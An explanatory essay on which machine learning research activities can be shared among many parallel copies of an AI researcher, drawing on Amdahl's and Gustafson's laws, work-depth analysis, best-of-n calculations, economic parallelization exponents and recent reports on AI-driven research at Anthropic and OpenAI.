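# Classifying machine learning research activities by how well they parallelize

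## Why it matters which research work can be shared among copies

Research work parallelizes when several workers can do parts of it at the same time and then combine their results. Some machine learning research parallelizes almost perfectly, while some hardly does because each step needs the result of the step before. This difference has always mattered to people who run laboratories, but it matters more now that AI systems do a good part of the research themselves. A laboratory with one AI system able to do research can run thousands of copies at once, paying only for the computing. What it gets for that money depends on which parts of the work the copies can share.

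### How a language model gets built

A language model is a program that produces text, and its behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. An algorithm sets the parameters during a training run. The model predicts text or attempts tasks, and after each batch the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model does slightly better on the next. Researchers choose the data, the internal layout of the model, the rule for adjusting it, and the tests for judging the result.

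Most of those choices are first tested at small scale, because a full-size run costs too much for trying things out. The largest runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher with an idea first tries it on a small model and compares the result with an unchanged run. If the idea helps, it gets a somewhat larger trial. Many ideas are dropped along the way, and the few that survive are combined in the next large run.

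OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how its own researchers use AI, describes much the same process. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and put the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole loop.

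It is still unclear how well small runs predict large ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed: small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, though researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones. If small runs predict well, a laboratory can try a thousand ideas side by side, but if only large runs are informative, it can test only a handful, however many copies of an AI researcher it has.

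### Copies and speed

A copy is one running instance of an AI system that does research work. The laboratory trains the system once, loads the same parameters onto as many chips as it can spare, and gives each copy its own task. Serial speed is how fast a single copy thinks and acts. "Thirty times the research labor" could mean thirty copies or one copy running at thirty times the speed, which would have different effects on research.

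If a job has thirty steps that each take one copy a day at ordinary speed, a single copy running thirty times as fast finishes the job in a day, whether or not the steps depend on each other. Thirty ordinary copies also finish in a day if the steps are independent. But if every step needs the result of the last, they take thirty days, with twenty-nine of them idle at any moment. By this calculation, the fast copy always finishes at least as soon as the thirty slower ones, because it can do their tasks in turn.

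Thinking faster speeds up real research less than proportionally, because much of the working day goes to waiting for experiments such as training runs, which faster thinking does not shorten. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 blog post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, treats the speedup of the same workers as a separate quantity, "serial labor acceleration". Its author guesses that a fivefold acceleration would double the overall pace of AI progress. He was disputing an estimate by Anthropic that would put the requirement nearer fortyfold, if the company's "productivity uplift" means the same thing. Both figures concern speed, and extra copies should help less than the same multiple of speed wherever the work has steps that must come in order.

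### Why twice the researchers need not mean twice the progress

A second factory with its own workers and machines doubles output, but a second research team may not. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams that work out the same algorithm leave the world with one algorithm. Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else, so somebody needs to produce it only once. A second discovery has some value as a check on the first, which matters in a field where results often fail to hold up, but a hundredth has almost none.

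*Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip research in the age of AI agents, likewise warns people deciding what to work on that parallel lines of research may rediscover the same innovations, diluting the return on all of them. It also gives a reason to think the loss is only partial. Even if several groups set automated loops to optimize the same kind of program, their strategies and prompts will probably differ, so there would be something to gain from combining their results.

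Copies of a single model start from identical parameters, so copies that face the same question tend toward the same ideas. Trammell, head of economics at the research organization Epoch AI, suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to learn in time how to make copies differ, perhaps by more than human colleagues do. He also thinks copies already have an advantage over new employees, who spend months learning how things work. A new copy can start with the full context of an old one and read its code and experiment logs. Today's copies therefore probably repeat one another more than people would, but are easier to coordinate. Which effect is larger may well depend on the kind of work.

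Even a laboratory that eliminated all duplication would still have to do some steps in order. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want it to produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, and will probably need several rounds of this before the factory improves. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes in parallel. How much work people or copies can share therefore depends partly on their tools, so any rating of how well an activity parallelizes applies to a particular date.

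### Testing learning rates and tracing a failure

The learning rate sets how far each adjustment in a training run moves the parameters. A rate that is too low makes training slow, while one that is too high may prevent it from converging. To find a good value for a small model, a researcher can start 100 runs that are identical except for the learning rate and keep the one that ends with the lowest error. The runs don't depend on each other, so with enough chips the whole test takes as long as a single run, and the researcher then only has to compare 100 numbers. This is search-like work, in which independent attempts can run at the same time and only the best result matters.

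Some of the most parallel work in machine learning consists of launching many runs, and it hardly needs 100 copies of an AI researcher. One copy can launch all the runs with a short script, and the limit is the number of chips. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that extra copies are useful for parallel work.

Suppose that two weeks into a large training run, the error, which had been falling steadily, jumps and stays high. The cause might be a bad stretch of data, a faulty chip, a rounding problem in the arithmetic, or a mistake in the code that shows up only at this size. A researcher reads the logs, forms a guess, reruns part of the training with one thing changed, and uses the result to decide where to look next. A hundred copies could test a hundred possible causes at once, which would help if the real cause were among them. But often nobody thinks of the real cause until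 several results have come in. Work like this is single-threaded, because each step depends on the result of the last and the reasoning has to take all the earlier results into account.

A laboratory can't turn the second kind of problem into the first just by adding computing and trying everything, because there can be far too many candidates. Trammell gives the extreme case of a model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, which has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing them all with present technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Before any search can start, somebody has to narrow the candidates to a number that chips can handle, and that narrowing may be the hard, sequential part.

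### One project sooner, or more projects

Copies can help a laboratory finish a given project earlier or finish more projects in the same time. People who talk about "faster research" often don't specify which they mean. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still requires, draws on older results from computing that distinguish the two. Under Amdahl's law, from 1967, the part of a job that must run in sequence limits the speedup from parallel processors. Gustafson's law, from 1988, is a reply based on the idea that people can use more processors to take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Under Brooks's law, from software project management, communication overhead grows with the square of team size.

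The benefit of extra copies can depend heavily on whether they share one project or work on separate ones. Suppose a project takes one copy ten weeks, with six weeks of work that copies can split evenly and four weeks of steps that must be done in order. Thirty copies sharing the project would finish it in 4.2 weeks, a little over twice as fast, not counting time spent on coordination. If each copy instead worked on its own ten-week project, the laboratory would have thirty finished projects after ten weeks, provided that it had enough chips for all the experiments and the projects did not overlap.

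For a laboratory that wants thirty unrelated small improvements, thirty times as much research is far better than research at twice the speed. But projects are often related, and one finished in week four might have shown that twenty of the others were not worth starting. Progress between generations of models is limited in a similar way, because even if many good ideas are ready at once, they have to wait for the next core training run, which takes months. Developers can partly get around this by repeatedly improving a finished model after its main training, though Chan and colleagues, who mention this workaround, say it is unclear how far it can go.

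Speeding up one step also shifts the bottleneck to another. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude, Anthropic's AI system, came to write more of the company's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck. More generally, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

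### What laboratories already run, and what nobody has measured

AI companies already run large numbers of copies at once. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. At OpenAI, agents put in less working time than the research staff until June 2026, but by mid-August they put in 3.1 workdays for every human one. A growing number of OpenAI researchers run four or more agents at once. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and they stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Their attention therefore limits how many copies each of them can keep usefully busy.

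Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one developer's present computing could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They divide the output of OpenAI's chips, on the order of 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model produces on research tasks with a limit of up to eight hours. The result is 20 million researchers, with an allowance for error of about ten times in either direction. This calculation gives every researcher-day equal value, however many researchers run at once. The paper lists duplicated effort and the difficulty of parallelizing the most valuable research among the frictions that could hold progress back.

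The most direct outside look at one laboratory is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them around 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 can't be read as the part of the work that fails to parallelize, because the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews about a recent model, while the 1.9 describes a whole year. Neither number shows how much of the gain came from running more copies and how much from working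 faster. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, but outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Trammell writes that the narrower question of how much research a growing number of copies can share has "barely been studied", and that the growth models economists use assume an answer. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined problem and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. That would give a good answer for that problem, but a laboratory's work consists of many different activities, and ones that parallelize well can occur alongside ones that do not.

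The classification starts from a list of AI researchers' activities, meaning kinds of work within a project, such as debugging or analyzing results. Each activity is rated on four measures: serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another; independence of attempts, how much separate attempts differ in what they try and how they fail; ease of checking, how easily and reliably somebody can tell a good result from a bad one; and difficulty of merging, the work of fitting separately produced pieces together. The ratings draw on interviews with researchers, data on tasks, experiments with AI agents, and the history of science, including how often people working separately have made the same discovery. The ratings are then combined into an estimate of how much running more copies would help. No published study has yet scored the whole list this way, so the ratings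 are judgments, and a reader who weighs the same evidence differently could reasonably arrive at others.

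## Listing what AI researchers do

Rating research activities first requires deciding how finely to divide the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay about the company's use of AI in its own research, divides the work of building a leading model into two broad categories. One is engineering, which includes writing the code and setting up the infrastructure. Testing 100 learning rates and tracing a failure in a large training run would probably both count as engineering, but they parallelize to different degrees, so a single rating would be wrong for at least one of them.

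A very long list has different problems. Rating sixty tasks on four measures takes 240 judgments, and there is no good evidence for most of them. Splitting the work into many small tasks also makes it look easier to share among people than it is. A researcher who writes some code, hits an error and changes the plan may do three listed tasks in ten minutes, and three people could not do them any faster.

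### Eight researchers describe their work

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a study for Epoch AI, reports on one-hour interviews with eight machine learning researchers and engineers. Four of them had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in leading open-source projects, and two were graduate students. Owen asked them to describe a typical day, marked recurring themes in their answers, and then went through the answers again to count how many people shared each theme. Owen scheduled only ten to twenty minutes of each interview for describing the work, and most of the rest for forecasts about automation and possible tests for AI agents.

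Owen based his themes on an existing description of research as a loop of designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results, and filled it in with examples from the interviews. He ended up with six areas.

| Area | Subdivisions | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning; detailed planning | Working out which problem is important and leaves room for progress |
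| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering; performance engineering; debugging | Writing a first version, then timing it to find the slow parts |
| Running experiments | Organizing distributed training; monitoring training runs | Keeping a large spreadsheet of planned training jobs |
| Analyzing results | None | Reading a model's wrong answers to see what most of them have in common |
| Communication | Formal writing; informal communication | Answering questions that are holding up a project |
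| Studying other work | None | Checking that an idea is really new |

"Designing experiments" here is mostly programming. Prototype engineering produces the first working version of an experiment, while performance engineering changes existing code to improve something measurable, such as its speed. Distributed training means spreading one training run over many chips.

Only two of the eight interviewees described running experiments as a distinct kind of work, but for them it was a large part of the job. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned it. The findings therefore depend a good deal on who is interviewed, and eight people are too few to show what is typical of a large laboratory.

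### Quick ideas and slow engineering

Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and creating hypotheses are very important to a project. One said that if the topic is unimportant, everything that follows from it is too. But this work seemed to take little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging took much more, and all eight participants described how time-consuming they could be. One estimated that debugging takes about 70 percent of coding time, if debugging includes everything after the code first fails.

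Owen did not measure how researchers spend their time, and the participants' own estimates varied widely. When he asked how much work they would save if an agent could carry out well-defined experiments, one said 60 percent of their time and another said "hours or days in a multi-month project", though both could be right about their own jobs. Owen suggested recording researchers' screens to get real figures. Until then, any calculation that weights activities by their share of researchers' time relies on guesses.

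By Amdahl's law, even an activity that takes little time can limit how much copies speed up a project. If planning takes 5 hours of a 100-hour project, and copies cut the other 95 hours to 9.5 but don't shorten the planning, planning grows from a twentieth of the project's time to about a third.

Owen also asked participants for forecasts of the next five years, which are now largely out of date. Two participants expected AI to help only with easier programming, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected agents to implement and run experiments from descriptions in ordinary language. One of the pessimists called a 20 to 50 percent productivity gain an optimistic upper limit. Less than two years later, The Next Web reported that Claude wrote 80 percent of Anthropic's code. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is progressing at nearly twice its earlier rate,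 and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate measures the whole company's progress rather than one person's productivity, but it fits the two most optimistic forecasts much better than the others.

The participants did better at predicting the order in which AI would take over research activities. All eight expected it to take over coding and debugging before hypotheses and analysis. Anthropic's study of sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, found that people still make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Those users come from many occupations, so they are only a rough guide to AI researchers. The share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over the study's seven months, so even accurate figures for how researchers divided their time in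 2024 might be misleading now.

### More than sixty tasks

Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) gives a longer and newer list. O*NET is a US government database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Its closest job to AI researcher at a leading company has 15 tasks, and the first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch's researchers think the breadth was probably unavoidable in a database that had to cover the whole economy, but it makes the tasks useless for following AI research in detail.

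The list of research tasks was drawn up in June 2026 from existing studies and brainstorming. It has over sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. Each category has inputs and outputs, which help in judging parallelization because they show which work has to wait for other work. "Run", for example, might start with a benchmark and the software around it and end with a set of results. Its three subdivisions are monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping models in public use reliable.

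Epoch considered organizing the list by stage of model development instead: pre-training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data; post-training, which refines it; and inference, which is running the finished model. But tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared in several stages, and some tasks would have fit none of them. The repetition would also be a nuisance when rating parallelization, since the work of writing code probably divides among copies in much the same way for pre-training and post-training experiments.

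Epoch's researchers split a task if its parts would plausibly become automated at very different times. They divided tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training method, into finer pieces because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. A list meant for parallelization should instead split a task if AI copies can share one part much more easily than another. For example, Epoch's heading "monitoring runs" covers both watching for problems and fixing a run. A hundred copies can watch a hundred runs, but they may not be much help in fixing one.

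Epoch rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2 it assists a person who still does most of the work. At 3 it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4 it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, which they describe as quite subjective.

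### Anthropic applies the scale to itself

Anthropic adopted this scale three months later. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced the company's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development happens at each level. According to Mint, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages. It put 26 percent of the work at level 4, where Claude "leads", up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, so about two thirds was at level 3. None was at level 5, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution on its own.

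Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists. Models might overrate other models' contributions or miss human work that left no record. An idea someone has while walking home may leave one line in a chat, while the resulting code runs to thousands. The index therefore probably captures engineering better than the planning that Owen's participants considered so important. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures of this kind, which would help.

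Even a perfect automation index would not show how well work parallelizes. Work is automatable if a machine can do it with little human help, and parallelizable if several workers can finish it sooner than one. Adjusting a model's parameters during a training run is fully automated. Many chips can share the arithmetic within each adjustment, but the adjustments must happen in order because each starts from the result of the last. Collecting people's opinions of a model's answers is easy to parallelize, since a thousand people can judge a thousand answers at once, but an AI system can't replace them if the laboratory wants to know what people think. Ratings like Epoch's help show which activities copies of an AI system can take on, but not how many copies are worth assigning to each.

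### Scoring the parts and scoring the whole

Rating activities one by one can also overstate a laboratory's ability to complete whole projects. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 461 tasks from 51 published AI papers. The agents sometimes scored 20 to 35 percent on single aspects of an experiment, such as its design or the correctness of the code, but they completed a whole, working experiment only 0.5 percent of the time.

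Multiplying the success rates of individual stages could produce most of that gap. If an experiment has four stages and an agent gets each one right 30 percent of the time, independently, it gets all four right 0.8 percent of the time. One of Owen's participants anticipated this problem and suggested grading an agent on perhaps 15 separate steps, since it might manage each of them but not all in sequence.

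The agents in that study are now old, and scores on related tests have risen fast. In CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems went from succeeding about 20 percent of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. As each stage becomes more reliable, the gap between success on single stages and success on whole experiments narrows. An agent that gets each of four stages right 99 percent of the time completes 96 percent of the experiments.

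While agents are still unreliable, how much it helps to run copies depends heavily on whether anyone can check each stage separately. Suppose an agent succeeds at each stage of a four-stage experiment 30 percent of the time. If ten copies each attempt the whole experiment, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8 percent. If all ten instead attempt the first stage, a perfect checker picks a correct result, and all ten continue from there, repeating this at each stage, the chance of finishing is about 89 percent, with no more attempts at any stage. Both figures assume that the copies fail independently, which copies of one model often won't. Still, the difference is a good reason to divide projects at points where somebody can tell whether the work so far is right.

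### Where lists go wrong

Research activities contain one another. A researcher who finds a bug while programming an experiment forms hypotheses about its cause, designs small experiments to test them, and analyzes the results before returning to the original program. Owen calls this process recursive. One participant expected a fairly complex training method to need about five rounds of debugging. Each round adds steps that somebody has to finish before the main experiment can continue, so the serial depth of "writing code" depends on the number of bugs.

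Nesting also makes it hard to tell how much time each activity takes. When people describe their day, most probably count the hypotheses they form while debugging as debugging. Some of the contrast between quick hypotheses and slow engineering may therefore come from how people label their work. Owen says that the time spent on planning is hard to specify because it overlaps with other work.

A single heading can cover very different kinds of work. Debugging includes fixing a program that stops with an error message, where a successful run is at least a quick sign that the fix worked. It also includes finding out why a program runs normally but gives wrong results. One participant described knowing from the mathematics that the results were wrong but having no error message to start from. Copies can try many fixes for a crash at once, but the search for a hidden error may be largely single-threaded.

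Dividing the work may also lose understanding that one activity provides for another. Two participants worried that researchers who didn't write their own code would not understand their experiments well enough to interpret them. One said that writing the code for something new means noticing every decision it requires, and remembering those decisions when something goes wrong later. If one copy of an AI system writes the code and another analyzes the results, the second has to recover that understanding from the files or do without it. AI systems can read files far faster than people, so this may be less of a problem for them, but only if the first copy recorded its reasons.

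AI systems that do research may also stop working the way people do. Epoch AI suggests, for example, that they might not need to write memos summarizing their main findings if they can communicate in other ways. It also warns that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, in which case a list of human tasks would miss what mattered. Some new work already has no counterpart in Owen's 2024 list. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

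Six activities are enough to separate the kinds of work that seem to parallelize differently, and a short list is easier to revise as the work changes. The list departs from Owen mainly by separating diagnosis from code, because finding an unknown cause is much harder to divide among copies than writing a program. It leaves out informal communication because much of it results from dividing the other activities and belongs under the difficulty of merging.

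- Ideas: choosing a direction, forming hypotheses, planning experiments, and reading earlier work.
- Code: writing a first working version, making it more efficient, and fixing errors whose cause is fairly plain.
- Running experiments: allocating chips, launching runs, and watching them.
- Diagnosis: finding out why a run failed or gave wrong results when the cause is unknown.
- Analysis: working out what the results mean and whether they support the hypothesis.
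- Writing: explaining the work in papers, reports, and documentation.

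## Scoring how well an activity parallelizes

A laboratory can give thirty copies the same task and keep the best result, split one task into thirty parts, or give each copy its own project. Repeating a task helps only if the attempts turn out differently and somebody can recognize a good one. Splitting a task helps only if the copies don't have to wait for one another and their parts fit together at the end. Separate projects avoid most of the waiting, but they may still duplicate one another.

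The four measures come from these conditions, and one question settles each of them.

| Measure | Question | Rating that favors many copies |
|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | With unlimited copies, what share of the time that one copy needs would still remain? | Low |
| Independence of attempts | After one attempt fails, is the next about as likely to succeed as before? | High |
| Ease of checking | If one result in thirty is good, how cheaply and reliably can somebody find it? | High |
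| Merge cost | Once every copy has finished, how much work remains before anyone can use the combined result? | Low |

Each rating is low, medium or high. For serial depth, "low" means that unlimited copies would cut the time to less than a tenth of the original, and "high" means that more than half of it would remain. These cutoffs are arbitrary, and the other three measures have no natural unit, so comparisons between activities are more informative than any single rating. Averaging the four ratings would be a mistake, because a bad rating on one measure can cancel the benefit of good ratings on the others.

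### Splitting one task

Amdahl's law gives the speedup when n workers share a fixed task:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work, measured in one worker's time, that the workers can divide evenly. If p is 0.9, thirty workers need 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.13 of the original time, so they finish 7.7 times as fast. Adding workers can never make the work more than 10 times as fast, because the undivided tenth always remains. Reaching 9 times takes 81 workers.

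In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, Amdahl made his argument in words, and the formula came later. He observed that for about ten years computers had spent a nearly constant share of their instructions on managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. It alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. For a laboratory with many AI copies, the same reasoning favors making each copy faster as well as adding more.

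Amdahl's law fits a laboratory that has one project and wants it done sooner. It misleads when people can change the task. Gustafson (1988) raised this objection in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, based on experience at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Three physics programs there had serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula would give speedups of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors, but Sandia reported 1,016 to 1,021. Its researchers had used the extra processors to run finer simulations, while serial parts such as loading the program took no longer than before.

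By Gustafson's method, one copy would need 27.1 times as long to do the work of thirty copies that spend a tenth of their time on serial steps and the rest on work they can share. This figure is a fair measure of their output if the laboratory wants all of it. An engineer can nearly always use a finer simulation, but the thirtieth variation on an experiment may not be worth running.

The serial share can also change when AI systems improve. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) assumes that a task consists of many small decisions and that some fraction of them are too novel for an AI agent. People have to make those decisions, which form the serial part of the task. In this model, human effort either grows in proportion to the task or stays constant, and better agents only lower the effort per unit of work. Treating all human decisions as serial seems too strict for a laboratory with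 many researchers, since two people can make unrelated judgments at the same time. Human judgment is serial when one decision depends on another, or when one person has to make them all.

### Work and depth

Amdahl's law divides a project into steps that only one worker can do and steps that any number can share. Most projects also have parts that three copies could share but thirty couldn't. Computer scientists describe such cases with two quantities. In *Parallel Algorithms*, Blelloch and Maggs define the work W of a computation as its total number of operations, and the depth D as the length of its longest chain of dependent operations. They call the ratio W/D the parallelism, and it is the largest speedup that extra processors can give.

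For example, adding 16 numbers with a running total takes 15 additions, one after another. But eight processors can add the numbers in pairs, four can then add those sums in pairs, and so on until one total is left. That still takes 15 additions, but the depth (the number of steps that must happen in sequence) is now 4, so the greatest possible speedup is 15/4, or 3.75.

By Brent's theorem, a project run on P processors takes at most about W/P + D, where W is the total work and D is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Suppose a research project contains 100 hours of work and its longest chain takes 20 hours. Ten copies need between 20 and 30 hours if they lose no time to coordination. Replacing them with a thousand copies would save at most ten hours.

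Both ways of adding the numbers give the same total, so depth depends on the method as well as the problem, and it is easy to overestimate. When people add two 1,000-digit numbers by hand, they take 1,000 steps in sequence, working column by column from the right, because each column might need a carry from the one before. Burch (2009), in *Introduction to parallel & distributed algorithms*, lists adding large numbers among the uses of a parallel technique called the prefix scan. Before any carry arrives, processors can work out whether each column will produce a carry, stop one, or pass one along. They then repeatedly combine these rules for neighboring columns, and after about ten rounds they know every carry.

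Copies could do something similar in research by preparing the next experiment for every likely result of the current one before it finishes. A rating of serial depth should therefore assume the best known method, though someone may later find a shorter one.

### Putting the pieces together

Merging can cancel most of the gain from splitting, even if the parts are completely independent. Mergesort divides a list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the sorted halves. Sorting 1,024 items takes about 10,000 steps. Different processors can sort the halves at the same time, but if a single processor does each merge, the last merge alone takes about 1,000 steps and the whole chain of merges takes about 2,000, so even unlimited processors sort the list only about five times as fast as one. Blelloch and Maggs identify the sequential merge as the bottleneck, and parallel merging methods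 remove most of it. Similarly, thirty copies might write thirty parts of a program in an hour, and one copy might then need a day to make the parts work together.

Copies that work on connected parts also have to keep one another informed. A group of n workers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 workers have 435 links and 60 have 1,770. This count, the basis of Brooks's law, fits a group in which everyone's work affects everyone else's. It is far too high if the workers only report to a coordinator, since 30 workers then need just 30 links, but they may have to wait for the coordinator. Blelloch and Maggs describe the same problem in computers whose processors all share a single channel, called a bus. The processors have to take turns, so the average time to reach memory grows in proportion to the number of processors.

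### What theory proves about serial work

For some problems, a shallow method may not exist. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) argues that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. Its example is sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a player can fill many of the blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles together may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

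Liu and colleagues formally define parallel problems as those in a class called TC, and call all others inherently serial. A problem belongs to TC if a network of simple logic gates can solve it within two limits. For an input of size N, the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of N, and the depth of the network no faster than a fixed power of log N. The logarithm grows very slowly. For a million items, the base-2 logarithm is only about 20.

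The standard candidate for an inherently serial problem is computing the output of a given network of logic gates. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, since each may need the outputs of earlier ones. This problem is P-complete, which means that any problem solvable in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of N) can be efficiently translated into it. A fast parallel method for it would therefore give fast parallel methods for all the others. Most experts doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has ruled it out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction between serial and parallel problems would collapse if one did exist.

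Under that assumption, they prove that in certain specially constructed problems, where an agent makes a sequence of decisions, even a nearly optimal strategy is inherently serial. They also prove that under some conditions, the steps a diffusion model takes to refine an image or text add only a constant amount of serial computation, however many there are. Their wider claim, that problems such as physical simulation and mathematical question answering are inherently serial, is partly a hypothesis. It also concerns the general case, so most practical examples might still have a parallel solution or a good enough parallel approximation.

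All of this applies to research activities only by analogy. Diagnosing a failed training run resembles evaluating a network of gates because each result determines the next step, but nobody has defined diagnosis as a problem with an input of size N. Researchers also learn from experiments, whose results they can't always compute in advance, and they may accept a fix without understanding why it works.

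The exponential growth in work needed to avoid serial steps does carry over. Liu and colleagues point out that one can guess a whole chain of steps and check the guesses in parallel, but the number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Suppose a diagnosis requires five choices in a row, with four options each. Copies could try all 1,024 sequences at once instead of waiting for each result. With ten choices there would be more than a million sequences, so extra copies can replace a few serial steps, but not many.

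Liu and colleagues also cite experiments on mathematics questions in which a model did better with one long chain of reasoning than with a majority vote among several attempts, when both used the same total amount of text. This is evidence for their hypothesis, but voting is a rather weak way to use parallel attempts. If only one attempt finds the right answer, that answer is outvoted, whereas a reliable checker would pick it out.

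### Repeating a task and keeping the best

If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, thirty independent attempts all fail about 21 percent of the time, so at least one succeeds about 79 percent of the time. Researchers use the name best-of-n for making many attempts and keeping the best. This calculation fits tasks with a clear test of success and attempts that fail for unrelated reasons. If the attempts all succeed or all fail together, the chance of getting a success stays at 5 percent. The chance of choosing a successful result is also 5 percent if the attempts are independent but nobody can tell which ones succeeded, because someone then has to pick one at random.

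Most real cases fall between 5 and 79 percent. Suppose copies can solve one task in ten, and succeed half the time on those, but never solve the other nine. A single attempt at a random task succeeds 5 percent of the time, as before. Thirty attempts solve almost every task the copies can solve, so their success rate is about 10 percent. Somebody who measured the 5 percent across many tasks and put it into the formula would expect nearly eight times as many successes. Asking whether the attempts are independent would reveal this mistake early, because after one failure the chance that the next attempt succeeds drops from 5 percent to 2.6 percent.

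Imperfect checking also limits the gain, even when the attempts are independent. Suppose the checker accepts every correct result and one in twenty of the wrong ones, and wrong results are so common that they make up about half of what it accepts. If the laboratory picks at random from the accepted results, it gets a correct one 49 percent of the time with thirty attempts and only 51 percent with a million. After a certain point, a better checker helps far more than extra copies.

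Laboratories can make attempts more independent by choosing what each copy tries. Blelloch and Maggs describe a similar problem in parallel computing, where identical processors in the same position must make different choices from their neighbors, and handle it by having each processor choose at random. Giving copies random starting points or different assignments might also help, but only if the copies don't drift back to the same idea.

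*AgentRxiv* (2025) shows how much effort can overlap. It compared one automated laboratory, a group of AI agents that ran experiments and wrote papers, with three such laboratories working in parallel. The single laboratory wrote 40 papers, and its methods reached 78.2 percent accuracy. The three wrote 120 papers between them and reached 79.8 percent, a difference small enough that it could be luck, though they reached intermediate levels of accuracy sooner, at a total cost of about $280. *AgentRxiv* attributes part of the inefficiency to laboratories testing similar ideas before they could learn from one another's results.

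### Reducing everything to one exponent

Economic models of research are usually less detailed and assume that n workers count as n^λ workers, where λ (lambda) is the parallelization exponent, between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 every worker counts fully, and at λ = 0 extra workers add nothing. At λ = 0.4, fifty workers count as about 4.8, and each doubling of the workforce multiplies its contribution by about 1.32. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ by its common name, the "stepping-on-toes parameter", which refers to the partial duplication of work among parallel researchers when λ is below 1.

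Papers apply the exponent λ to different quantities, so a value from one may not fit another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies it to the number of researchers, while *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to a combination of labor and the computing used for experiments. Suppose λ is 0.75 and doubling labor alone raises that combination by 41 percent. Doubling the number of researchers then speeds up progress by 30 percent, compared with 68 percent if λ applies directly to their number. The extra loss comes from a shortage of computing, not from duplicated ideas.

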